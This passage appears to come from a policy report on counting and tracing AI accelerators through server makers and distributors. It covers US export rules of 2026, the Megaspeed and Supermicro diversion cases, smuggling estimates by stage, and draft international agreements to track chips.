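bne IntelliNews' *Singapore’s chip fraud scandal has global repercussions* (2025) reports that the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia in December 2024 how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia then told Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on their customers in Southeast Asia. If Supermicro made these checks, it had a list of customers and some record of what its staff found, which it could have shared. Nvidia's request evidently influenced Supermicro more than a foreign police force's did, since Supermicro depends on Nvidia for supply.

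The US and Singaporean governments seem to have shared little information, even about their suspicions. BIS inspected Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, with Alice Huang present, and the ministry said this was when Singapore first learned of American interest in the company. But the New York Times' sources said that US officials had told Singapore and Malaysia about their concerns after the visit in September 2024. One of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete, unless the warning never reached the people responsible.

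### Insufficient evidence

In February 2026 the police concluded, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, that there was not enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed. They also barred her from returning and gave back her passport, which they had held since June 2025. The ministry said the police had not investigated her for espionage.

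The finding concerns one person, and it does not establish that the declarations were true. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, connects the finding to the limited information Singapore had received from the United States and other countries. Outsiders cannot tell whether Supermicro's records would have changed the outcome. The records might have cleared her, or had nothing to do with Megaspeed's servers. Aivres's records look more relevant to the 50,000, but the ministry's statement does not mention Aivres.

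A separate Singaporean case suggests that police can count servers exactly when the companies involved are within their reach. Prosecutors have brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. According to the charges, his companies bought the servers despite having grounds to suspect a connection to crimes committed by Aperia. Singapore has also charged Aperia, so both the seller and the buyers were under investigation there. The charges are unproven.

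An agreement could give investigators that kind of access across borders. The simplest rule would require server makers to answer questions about particular serial numbers from any member government within a fixed time. Police in Singapore would then send Aivres or Supermicro a list of serial numbers from shipping papers and ask who bought the servers and where they went. Each answer would reveal only a few sales, not a whole customer list. A shared register could handle routine requests without involving the server maker. Requests would still fail if the police had no serial numbers, which is likely when customs papers give only a value and a model. Exporters would therefore have to declare the serial numbers.

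The investigation into Megaspeed and six people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Malaysia is also investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any accelerators. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, but after months of work his officials had not established whether it had. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, calls for meaningful checks on end users after the sale. For Megaspeed's 136,000 accelerators, such checks would have to begin with the number that Aivres shipped, which no one has published.

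## What the law makes server makers and distributors report

If today's American rules had applied when Aivres supplied Megaspeed, Aivres would have needed a US licence for every shipment to Malaysia and Indonesia, and would have had to state in its applications how many servers it planned to send. The change comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies have to obey it even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

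In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### Five countries and a monthly report

Anyone who sends advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, as does anyone who transfers them within one of those countries. BIS chose the five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries with such a requirement at about 45. Taiwan is not among them, so the rule would have required Supermicro to get a licence for its sale to the Thai buyer but not for its sale to Flying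 Tiger.

A chip subject to US export rules remains subject to them after a foreign company puts it into a board or server (National Law Review, 2026). A Taiwanese ODM therefore needs a US licence to sell servers containing such chips to a Thai company.

The main exemption is for recipients with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. To use it, the seller must send BIS a monthly report, which has to give:

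- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's export classification, name and stock number
- its total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

Sellers do not have to report serial numbers. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a seller that shipped servers on 30 November 2026 had to report them the next day. A large server maker can probably meet that deadline using data from its shipping system, but small distributors may often have to send corrections.

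The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says in its opening summary that recipients must report, but its detailed text gives the duty to the exporter, as does A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS would have a second figure for every shipment if recipients also had to report, but it gets only the seller's.

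The TPP figure may be useful for counting. Suppose a seller reports a quantity of 50 for a B300 product with a TPP of 432,000, without making clear whether it means accelerators, servers or racks. One B300 accelerator has a TPP of about 54,000, so each unit must contain eight of them, and the shipment must contain 400. BIS could work this out without asking the seller.

Without serial numbers, though, BIS may count the same servers twice. If a server maker sells those 50 servers to a distributor, which sells them to an American cloud company in Johor, the maker and the distributor may both have to report all 50. BIS would have to match the two reports by date, stock number and name.

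The report also leaves out much of what happens in the five countries. Supermicro and Wiwynn both have factories in Johor. Supermicro is American, so Nvidia's deliveries to its factory probably qualify for the exemption and appear in the monthly reports. Wiwynn is Taiwanese and can't use the exemption, so its suppliers need a licence unless they can use a separate exception for manufacturing, which BIS kept. Accelerators delivered under that exception would not appear in the monthly reports, even though the two factories do much the same work.

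### The threshold of 12 million

Everywhere outside the United States, the rule also requires a seller to have a licence if it knows that the accelerators are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries count too.

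National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) shows how this converts into hardware. TPP depends on how many multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total) a chip can do per second, and on the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-accumulates per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

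An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96. A data centre can therefore provide the power of 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. Press reports round this to 750. With newer hardware the threshold is lower still:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
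| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 accelerator | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| B300 accelerator | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At about 10 kilowatts each, 95 H100 servers would draw less than one megawatt before cooling. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the servers over several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one.

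To show that it did not know about such customers, a seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on them, including who owns and controls them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Server makers will therefore collect a lot of information about who rents accelerators, but the rule doesn't require them to collect the number installed.

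The only regular filing in this part of the rule is for data centres whose Chinese customers use the computing power solely to recommend products or content, as online shops do. The seller needs no licence for these sales if it reports the customer, the total TPP provided and the checks it made. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the seller files this report online. Total TPP is not enough to work out the number of chips, since 24 million TPP could come from about 1,516 H100s or 444 B300s.

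This part of the rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was outside its export rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud services but has not become law. A court might conclude that BIS lacks that authority without the bill. The monthly report would probably survive such a ruling because it is part of the controls on physical shipments, where BIS's authority is much better established.

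### Foundries and packaging firms

Packaging plants are in the best position to count accelerators, but their new duties mostly concern who designed a chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A BIS notice (2026) summarises the three ways to do so, which rely on a designer BIS has approved, a packaging firm BIS has approved, or a designer that meets the criteria to be "authorized".

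The November rule largely stops foundries and packaging firms from vouching for a chip themselves when its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country that faces tighter controls, including the five new ones. In those cases the designer generally has to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence for a controlled data-centre chip, whatever its destination, if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised and will have trouble immediately unless BIS has already approved them.

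Nvidia is an approved designer, so its accelerators can go through packaging much as before. The rule's changes for packaging firms don't seem to require them to report how many Nvidia packages they finish each month. BIS will therefore receive server makers' counts for some sales in five countries, but not the packaging count, which would be the most useful one for checking them.

| Sale | What the seller files | Units | Serial numbers |
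| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To an American company in one of the five countries | Monthly report | Yes | No |
| To anyone else in those countries | Licence application before the sale | Yes, as a maximum | Not as a rule |
| To a data centre above the 12 million threshold | Licence application before the sale | Yes, as a maximum | Not as a rule |
| To a data centre that qualifies for the recommendation exemption | Online report | No, only TPP | No |
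| To an ordinary data centre in Japan | No report under this rule | No | No |

Exporters in the United States also declare the quantity and value of most shipments to customs, whatever the destination. But a server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Japan never passes through an American port, so American customs has no record of it.

### What sellers must keep on file

Companies keep much more information than BIS receives. American export rules require them to keep records of each export, such as contracts, invoices, shipping papers and correspondence, for five years, and to hand them over if BIS asks. The records for a server that Aivres exported in June 2024 should exist until at least June 2029. The Singaporean police can't demand records under these rules, which is one reason they depended so heavily on American help.

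The duty to keep records covers only those a company already has. A server maker that links every accelerator's serial number to a server and a buyer must keep that list, but a distributor that writes only "10 servers" on an invoice doesn't have to create one.

BIS also recommends checks for sellers to make before a sale. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, lists eleven warning signs. Some concern the customer's history, such as a sharp rise in orders after October 2022, when the controls began. Others concern addresses, such as a virtual office, a private home or a site shared with a blacklisted company. The list also includes data centres that can't confirm that they have enough power, cooling or space, and cloud companies that can't confirm that their users aren't headquartered in China.

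Flying Tiger's site would have triggered the warning about power and space. Staff from Nvidia and Supermicro saw the site four months after BIS published the list, and the order still went through.

The guidance suggests that sellers ask customers whether they will use, stock or resell the goods, and to whom they would resell them. It also recommends visits to the data centre or confirmation by independent, certified auditors. If every distributor recorded this information, investigators could follow a server from sale to sale. The guidance does not mention serial numbers. Sellers don't have to follow it, but ignoring a warning sign can count against them later.

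### Limits that depend on a count

The November rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. That rule relied far more on quantities. It would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards its country's limit. Large cloud companies with a special authorisation could have kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country with a limit.

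A yearly limit per customer is hard for a seller to apply. If a buyer had ordered 900 H100s from Supermicro and 900 from Dell, each order would have been well within the limit and both companies' records would have been correct, but the total of 1,800 would have exceeded the limit. Only the buyer would have known, unless BIS had collected both companies' sales and added them up.

Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, licences for certain accelerators sold to China require that shipments of the product to China and Macau be at most 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 200,000 units of a model to American customers, it can ship 100,000 to China and Macau. But if 20,000 of the 200,000 went into servers that an OEM sold for use in Europe, the limit is 90,000. Nvidia needs the server makers' figures to calculate the limit correctly,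 because its own are estimates.

### The Chip Security Act and Malaysia's plan

Congress has considered requiring more. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require companies to equip exported accelerators with a way to verify their location, and would require licence holders to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. That record would be close to the register needed for reconciliation, and it would cover accelerators after the last sale.

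The bill has probably not become law, since detailed summaries of the controls by Legal 500 and A&O Shearman, both from late November 2026, do not mention it. Nvidia's plan to make some foreign cloud companies install tracking software partly overlaps with the bill, but Nvidia would receive the data instead of the government.

Malaysia's plan is at an even earlier stage. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. It covers the plan in one sentence, which doesn't specify when the requirement will start, how often data centres must report or whether they will have to give serial numbers.

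Malaysia already requires export permits for these accelerators, so the plan would give officials figures for both imports and exports. If data centres declared 200,000 imported accelerators and permits covered the export of 15,000, the country should still hold 185,000. Officials could compare that total with the number the data centres were running, using the power figures as a rough check.

The balance would fail if only data centres had to report, because server factories in Johor also import accelerators and a trading company can hold servers without running a data centre. Officials would need figures from assemblers and distributors to tell whether a missing server was in a warehouse or had left the country.

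Taiwan's officials also have records of some exports, from permits and from their inspections of Nvidia and Supermicro shipments. These national systems could support an agreement if they all counted accelerators in the same unit, but nobody has coordinated them yet.

### Can BIS check what it receives?

A false monthly report violates export law, which gives companies a strong reason to be honest but doesn't help BIS find false reports. To find them, BIS can compare a seller's report with earlier reports and with Nvidia's sales, and it can send someone to look.

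BIS has few people to send on checks. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year worldwide, on every kind of controlled product from machine tools to aircraft parts. Staffing may have improved since, but four of the five newly controlled countries are in the region that had a single officer.

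The known visits also suggest that more officers would not be enough. BIS went to Megaspeed's sites in September 2024 and June 2025, and to the Thai buyer's warehouse in December 2025. It has not published a count from any of these visits, and at the warehouse the officer allegedly saw dummies. If a report lists only quantities, an officer can count the servers in a room but can't confirm that they are the ones reported.

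The reports should still help BIS use its visits better. It can rank recipients by the number of accelerators they have received and visit the largest first. Because each report names the parent companies, BIS can also add up purchases by subsidiaries that look unrelated. This would have been difficult with customs data.

Visits also require the host government's cooperation. BIS will consider each country's cooperation when it reviews licence applications for the five countries, so their governments now have a reason to let BIS officers in.

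### A comparison with medicines

The United States has already built a system for tracing individual packages through wholesalers, for prescription medicines. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 aimed to keep counterfeit and stolen drugs out of pharmacies. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer prints a barcode on each package with a product code, a serial number, a batch number and an expiry date.
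2. Whoever sells the package sends the buyer an electronic record with the serial number.
3. The buyer compares the record with what has arrived.
4. If somebody suspects a fake, companies check the number with the manufacturer and trace the package back through its owners.

The companies keep the records themselves, and there is no central government database. Regulators can demand the records during an investigation. A similar arrangement might suit server makers, which don't want competitors or foreign governments to see their customer lists.

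Congress gave the drug industry ten years to phase in tracing, but that was not enough. The last stage, electronic tracing of individual packages, was due in November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration delayed enforcement for a year, then set separate dates for each group: May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, November 2025 for larger pharmacies and November 2026 for small ones. Server makers have some advantages over drug companies, since they handle far fewer units and the big factories already scan serial numbers.

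Sealed cases were a persistent difficulty. A wholesaler scans the label on a case of 48 bottles and relies on the manufacturer's record of what is inside, rather than opening the case to scan each bottle. If a worker replaced a damaged bottle without updating that record, the case would still contain 48 bottles, but the record would list the damaged bottle instead of its replacement. The mistake might not appear until a pharmacist opened the case and found a good medicine that the law did not allow the pharmacy to sell.

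The same can happen with a rack after a repair. If a technician swaps a faulty tray without updating the list, four serial numbers will be wrong, and a distributor that scans only the rack's label will pass the mistake on. The buyer can read the serial numbers from the running accelerators and correct the list without taking anything apart.

An agreement on accelerators would also have to trace them for longer than a medicine is traced. A medicine's record ends when the pharmacy dispenses it, because the patient uses it up. An accelerator can work for years after it is installed, and someone can move or resell it at any time. A copy of the medicine system would reliably record each accelerator's history up to its delivery, and the data centre would have to continue the record from there.

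## Where chips have leaked: assembly compared with other stages

Tracing needs to be strictest where accelerators have gone missing before, and server assembly has a reputation for leaks. An analysis by The Substrate found that four of six American prosecutions for chip smuggling involved purchases from server makers. But nearly all accelerators reach their users inside servers, so buying from a server maker is the ordinary way to get them. The finding doesn't establish that any accelerators went missing while an assembler had them.

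A better test is to sort the known leaks by where the chips left their declared path, whether at the foundry, the assembly plant, the server maker's sale, a later resale or the data centre.

### Dies from TSMC

The largest single leak happened at a foundry, before the chips had been built into accelerators that could be counted. American export rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had nevertheless made the chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo, a Chinese company that Huawei apparently used as a front, had placed the order. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denies any links to Huawei.

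According to a post on SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got about 2.9 million dies this way and paid around $500 million. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that the analyst Lennart Heim also arrives at about 3 million. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a figure of more than 2 million from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The CSIS figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the others, and 2.9 million is probably the best single number.

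Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million accelerators if none failed. Each die has roughly a third of an H100's computing power, which makes the stock equivalent to close to 1 million H100s. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025 and would have produced far less without it.

TSMC presumably billed Sophgo for every wafer, so its count is probably accurate. Estimates differ because outsiders haven't seen that count. TSMC was mistaken about its customer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an essay co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains that foundries relied on what designers told them about a chip and had trouble detecting false statements. BIS tightened the rules for foundries in January 2025 and again in November 2026. Morales (2026),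 in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that foundries can no longer take a customer's specifications on trust.

### How much has reached China

Finished accelerators leak too. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate leaves out servers that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its list of cases doesn't include the dies from TSMC.

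Epoch AI estimates the same quantity in two ways and combines them. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations. A simplified version, using the middle of each range, goes like this:

1. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Some of those units may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Thai buyer's servers did, and between none and all of the 50,000 accelerators missing at Megaspeed. That leaves about 191,000.
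3. Some of the reporting will be wrong, so Epoch AI keeps about 80%, or 153,000.
4. Most smuggling never comes to light. If the known cases are 25% of the total, the total is about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full model draws each input at random many times and gives a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI based its 25% figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note puts the top of the range at 60%. In the simplified version, a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million and 80% would give 190,000.

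The resale estimate starts with the dealers who sell smuggled accelerators in China, where the trade is legal. Epoch AI follows a study by the Center for a New American Security in assuming 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 accelerators a year. For 2025 it widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers. It also raises the maximum sales per dealer for April to July, when the United States had blocked the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. It then adds about a fifth for units that never pass through dealers. The median estimate is 700,000.

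The similar results are mildly reassuring, but some of the same accelerators probably appear in both sets of evidence. For sorting leaks by stage, the list of cases is more useful than the totals:

| Cases listed by Epoch AI | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Left the declared path after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro's Thai buyer | 80,000 | 141,000 | Server maker's sale |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Server maker's sale, if at all |
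| Aperia and Li Ming, in Singapore | 15,600 | 15,600 | Sale or resale in Singapore |
| Dealers known as Mike, William and Leslie Zhou | 9,200 | 9,200 | Sale through a middleman |
| Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor | 3,776 | 3,500 | Purchase by a US exporter |
| A student and a merchant in Shenzhen | 66 | 21 | Small purchases |

The two largest cases make up almost 90% of the computing power. In both, a server maker sold to a company that claimed to be the end user. Sales by server makers are therefore the main known route, by volume, through which finished accelerators have leaked, though Megaspeed's share may turn out to be zero.

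### On the factory floor

No theft or miscount inside an assembly plant appears in Epoch AI's list of cases, the American prosecutions, the Taiwanese case or the Malaysian seizures. In every case where the reports describe the goods, somebody obtained them after a plant had finished its work.

The absence of such cases is only moderate evidence that plants don't lose accelerators. A plant that lost a few modules would probably settle the matter with its customer or insurer. A miscount isn't a crime, and a clerk who corrected one would have no reason to make it public.

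Sales in China also suggest that chips leak in finished servers rather than from production lines. Accelerators stolen from a production line would probably be sold as loose modules or boards, but the Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI uses for 2025 mentioned servers from Supermicro, Dell and Asus, and described Supermicro's as popular on the black market. Someone could also steal a finished server from a loading dock, but all the known schemes used a purchase order, which is easier and gets the buyer thousands of servers instead of one.

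### Greg Lui's 27 servers

A case from October 2026 involves a reseller between the server maker and the supposed end user. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought servers from American manufacturers, claimed they were for customers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight companies send them on to China. Lui is presumed innocent. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment, according to its article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

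STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) describes one such transaction. In January 2024, Lui allegedly told a co-conspirator that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, and attached a form in which the company acknowledged that it could not resell them to restricted destinations. Later that month he ordered 27 from a manufacturer for $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

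The order and the email give the same number of servers, and only the destination was false. The manufacturer could rely on a signed form, much as Supermicro could rely on Flying Tiger's declaration. The indictment also mentions staged dummy servers, so somebody involved must have expected an inspection.

Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, notes that prosecutors have not named the manufacturer. Earthmade's website mostly offers servers based on Supermicro's hardware and one Dell model, which only hints at who made the servers in the alleged scheme.

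At $282,000 each, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers with 8,500 accelerators in total. The real number may be higher, since some of the servers contained older, presumably cheaper A100s. 8,500 would be the fourth-largest entry in Epoch AI's list, which came out five months before the charges and doesn't include Lui's case. His alleged scheme was running in 2023, so almost three years passed before the public heard about it. Epoch AI is probably right to assume that many cases are still hidden.

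### Servers seized in Kuala Lumpur

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in transit at a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). They valued the servers at RM52.9 million, or about $13 million. On 15 October they found 30 more in the same zone, worth RM49.5 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Customs suspects that one network was behind both shipments.

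If each server held eight accelerators, the 102 servers would contain 816. The October servers were worth more than twice as much per unit as the June ones, so they probably contained newer accelerators.

Customs linked at least five cases to the network, with seizures worth more than RM100 million. The two known seizures alone total RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably small, or officers reached them too late to seize much.

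Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the public does not know the type of chip, the country of manufacture, the destination or the recipient. Without these facts, it is impossible to tell at which stage the servers leaked. They might have come from a reseller, a dishonest end user or, in principle, a factory. The manufacturer could settle the question by looking up the serial numbers in its sales records.

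The shippers had declared the June servers as "computer components" and the October ones as "electronic components", so a count of accelerators based on customs declarations would have missed all 816.

### After installation

Evidence that anyone has removed servers from a working data centre is much weaker. The closest cases are a Megaspeed subsidiary in Indonesia, where police reportedly found empty racks during a raid, and an order arranged by the dealer known as William. According to Epoch AI's notes, the order was worth $120 million and destined for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. It was large enough that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 accelerators as diverted. If the inspectors saw them running, somebody must have moved them afterwards, but the published details don't establish that the inspectors did.

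Smugglers have little reason to install servers first, because it is less work to divert them while they are still in boxes. That may change as Nvidia's staff visit more data centres. Few people now check servers after installation, so few cases would probably be known even if such removals were common.

### Who gets prosecuted

The Department of Justice (2026) announced in November that the government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. It didn't list them, but six known cases fit:

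- The Supermicro case has three defendants.
- A Texas investigation led to charges against four: Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global and two other men. Authorities seized more than $50 million of accelerators, Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports.
- The two founders of ALX Solutions allegedly exported accelerators from California between 2022 and 2025. Investigators found at least 20 shipments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025).
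- Four people face charges in Florida, as the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out. This is apparently the Janford Realtor case in Epoch AI's list.
- Three people allegedly tried to get accelerators and Supermicro servers to China through Thailand. Nvidia told The Daily Signal that they failed its checks and received no accelerators from it.
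- Greg Lui is the only defendant in his case.

That makes 16 people and one company. The Substrate's six may be a different set. In this set, at least two cases involved servers bought from their maker, and the group in the Thai plot tried to buy some.

Six prosecutions are a small and biased sample. American prosecutors mostly reach people and companies with ties to the United States, while most assembly plants are in Asia. Police in Vietnam or Malaysia would handle a theft at a plant there. Investigators also look for illegal exports, so they start with suspicious customers and work back to whoever sold to them, often a server maker or its reseller.

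None of the six cases concerns a large American cloud company, although TrendForce estimates that the five biggest bought about 70% of Nvidia's racks in 2025. If the total was 25,000 racks, as KGI estimates, those five companies received about 1.26 million accelerators. A loss of 1% would be 12,600 accelerators, more than in any case on Epoch AI's list except the two largest. Such a loss is unlikely, because cloud companies run their own data centres and would lose money if hardware disappeared, but it would not lead to a smuggling charge unless somebody noticed it.

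Evidence from outside the courts is useful because it has different biases. C4ADS searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia accelerators, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records, it found at least 56 accelerators that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. These numbers are far smaller than Epoch AI's, and C4ADS considers them almost certainly an undercount. They also suggest that chips leak during resale and transit, but trade data record only goods that cross a border, so they could not show a loss inside a plant.

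### Wrong numbers or wrong buyers

An assembler can miscount its accelerators, or it can count them correctly and be wrong about who will use them. The great majority of known cases are of the second kind. TSMC probably knew how many dies it had made for Sophgo. Lui's manufacturer sold 27 servers, and all 27 allegedly went to China. The Thai and Taiwanese cases followed the same pattern.

Chip fabrication has the same weakness. It is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain, and TSMC has few sites and very precise production records, yet it still supplied around 2.9 million dies to the wrong company. Having few plants makes counting easier but doesn't help much to identify a front company. Assemblers have more customers to check, and some sell through distributors, so they will probably make such mistakes more often.

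There is much less evidence about how well assemblers count. Investigators have used sellers' records to trace suspicious hardware, which suggests that they find the records useful. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. By December 2026, prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. But investigators looking into one buyer check that buyer's orders, and would not notice a 1% error in the rest of a factory's records. No assembler has published a comparison of its totals with its suppliers'. Aivres's shipping figures remain unpublished even for Megaspeed, the one large case where the number of chips is in doubt.

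## What an agreement loses if server assemblers stay outside it

No treaty obliges assemblers to share their shipping figures with outsiders, though researchers have drafted several agreements that would track accelerators from the factory to the data centre. Most of the drafts cover chip factories and data centres carefully but hardly mention the companies in between. How much this omission matters depends on how many accelerators those companies hold at any time and how soon anyone would notice that some were missing.

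### What the drafts ask of assemblers

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under this treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. Training such AI takes thousands of accelerators, so the coalition would need to know where accelerators are.

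Any group of accelerators with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to list these accelerators, with their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would then have to update the lists at least every 90 days, announce each transfer at least 14 days in advance, and wait for the coalition's approval before making it.

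By this definition, three eight-accelerator H100 servers in one building exceed the limit, so practically every assembly plant would have to be a declared facility. The article on production also lists assembly among the activities to monitor, along with memory production, chip fabrication, testing and packaging. Where monitoring isn't feasible, production would stop. The article leaves the details of monitoring to an annex.

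The 90-day list suits data centres, where accelerators stay for years. An accelerator that spends a month in an assembly plant has only about a one-in-three chance of being there on the day of the list, so the plant's lists would omit about two thirds of the accelerators that pass through. The 14-day notice also suits assembly plants poorly. A plant that can build and ship a rack in 24 hours would have to announce the shipment long before it started work, or hold finished racks until approval came.

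To find accelerators that already exist, the plan also calls for governments to collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors, server brands and rack vendors. Scher and colleagues name Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo, but not Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, which build most of Nvidia's racks. The names may only be examples. But an ODM that works on consigned parts never sells the accelerators, so governments would need its warehouse and shipping records instead of sales records.

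*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes giving every powerful accelerator a cryptographic identifier, registered by its manufacturer. A central database would record each owner, each transfer and the declared use. Assemblers and distributors would presumably have to enter the chips they received and passed on. However, the proposed audits are for places that host the chips, such as AI labs and large data centres, so it is unclear who would check an assembler's entries. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a tracking system without routine checks could become symbolic.

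*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these two. By its count, six would track chip production, seven would keep a registry of chips' locations, and three would send inspectors to chip factories. The count for registries should probably be eight, since Al Ramiah's database would also record locations. None of the categories covers server assembly. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically sufficient to follow each accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They acknowledge that someone could acquire chips in transport, and that this gets easier as the number needed for a violation falls, but they expect the tracking to keep working.

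### How many accelerators have a known owner

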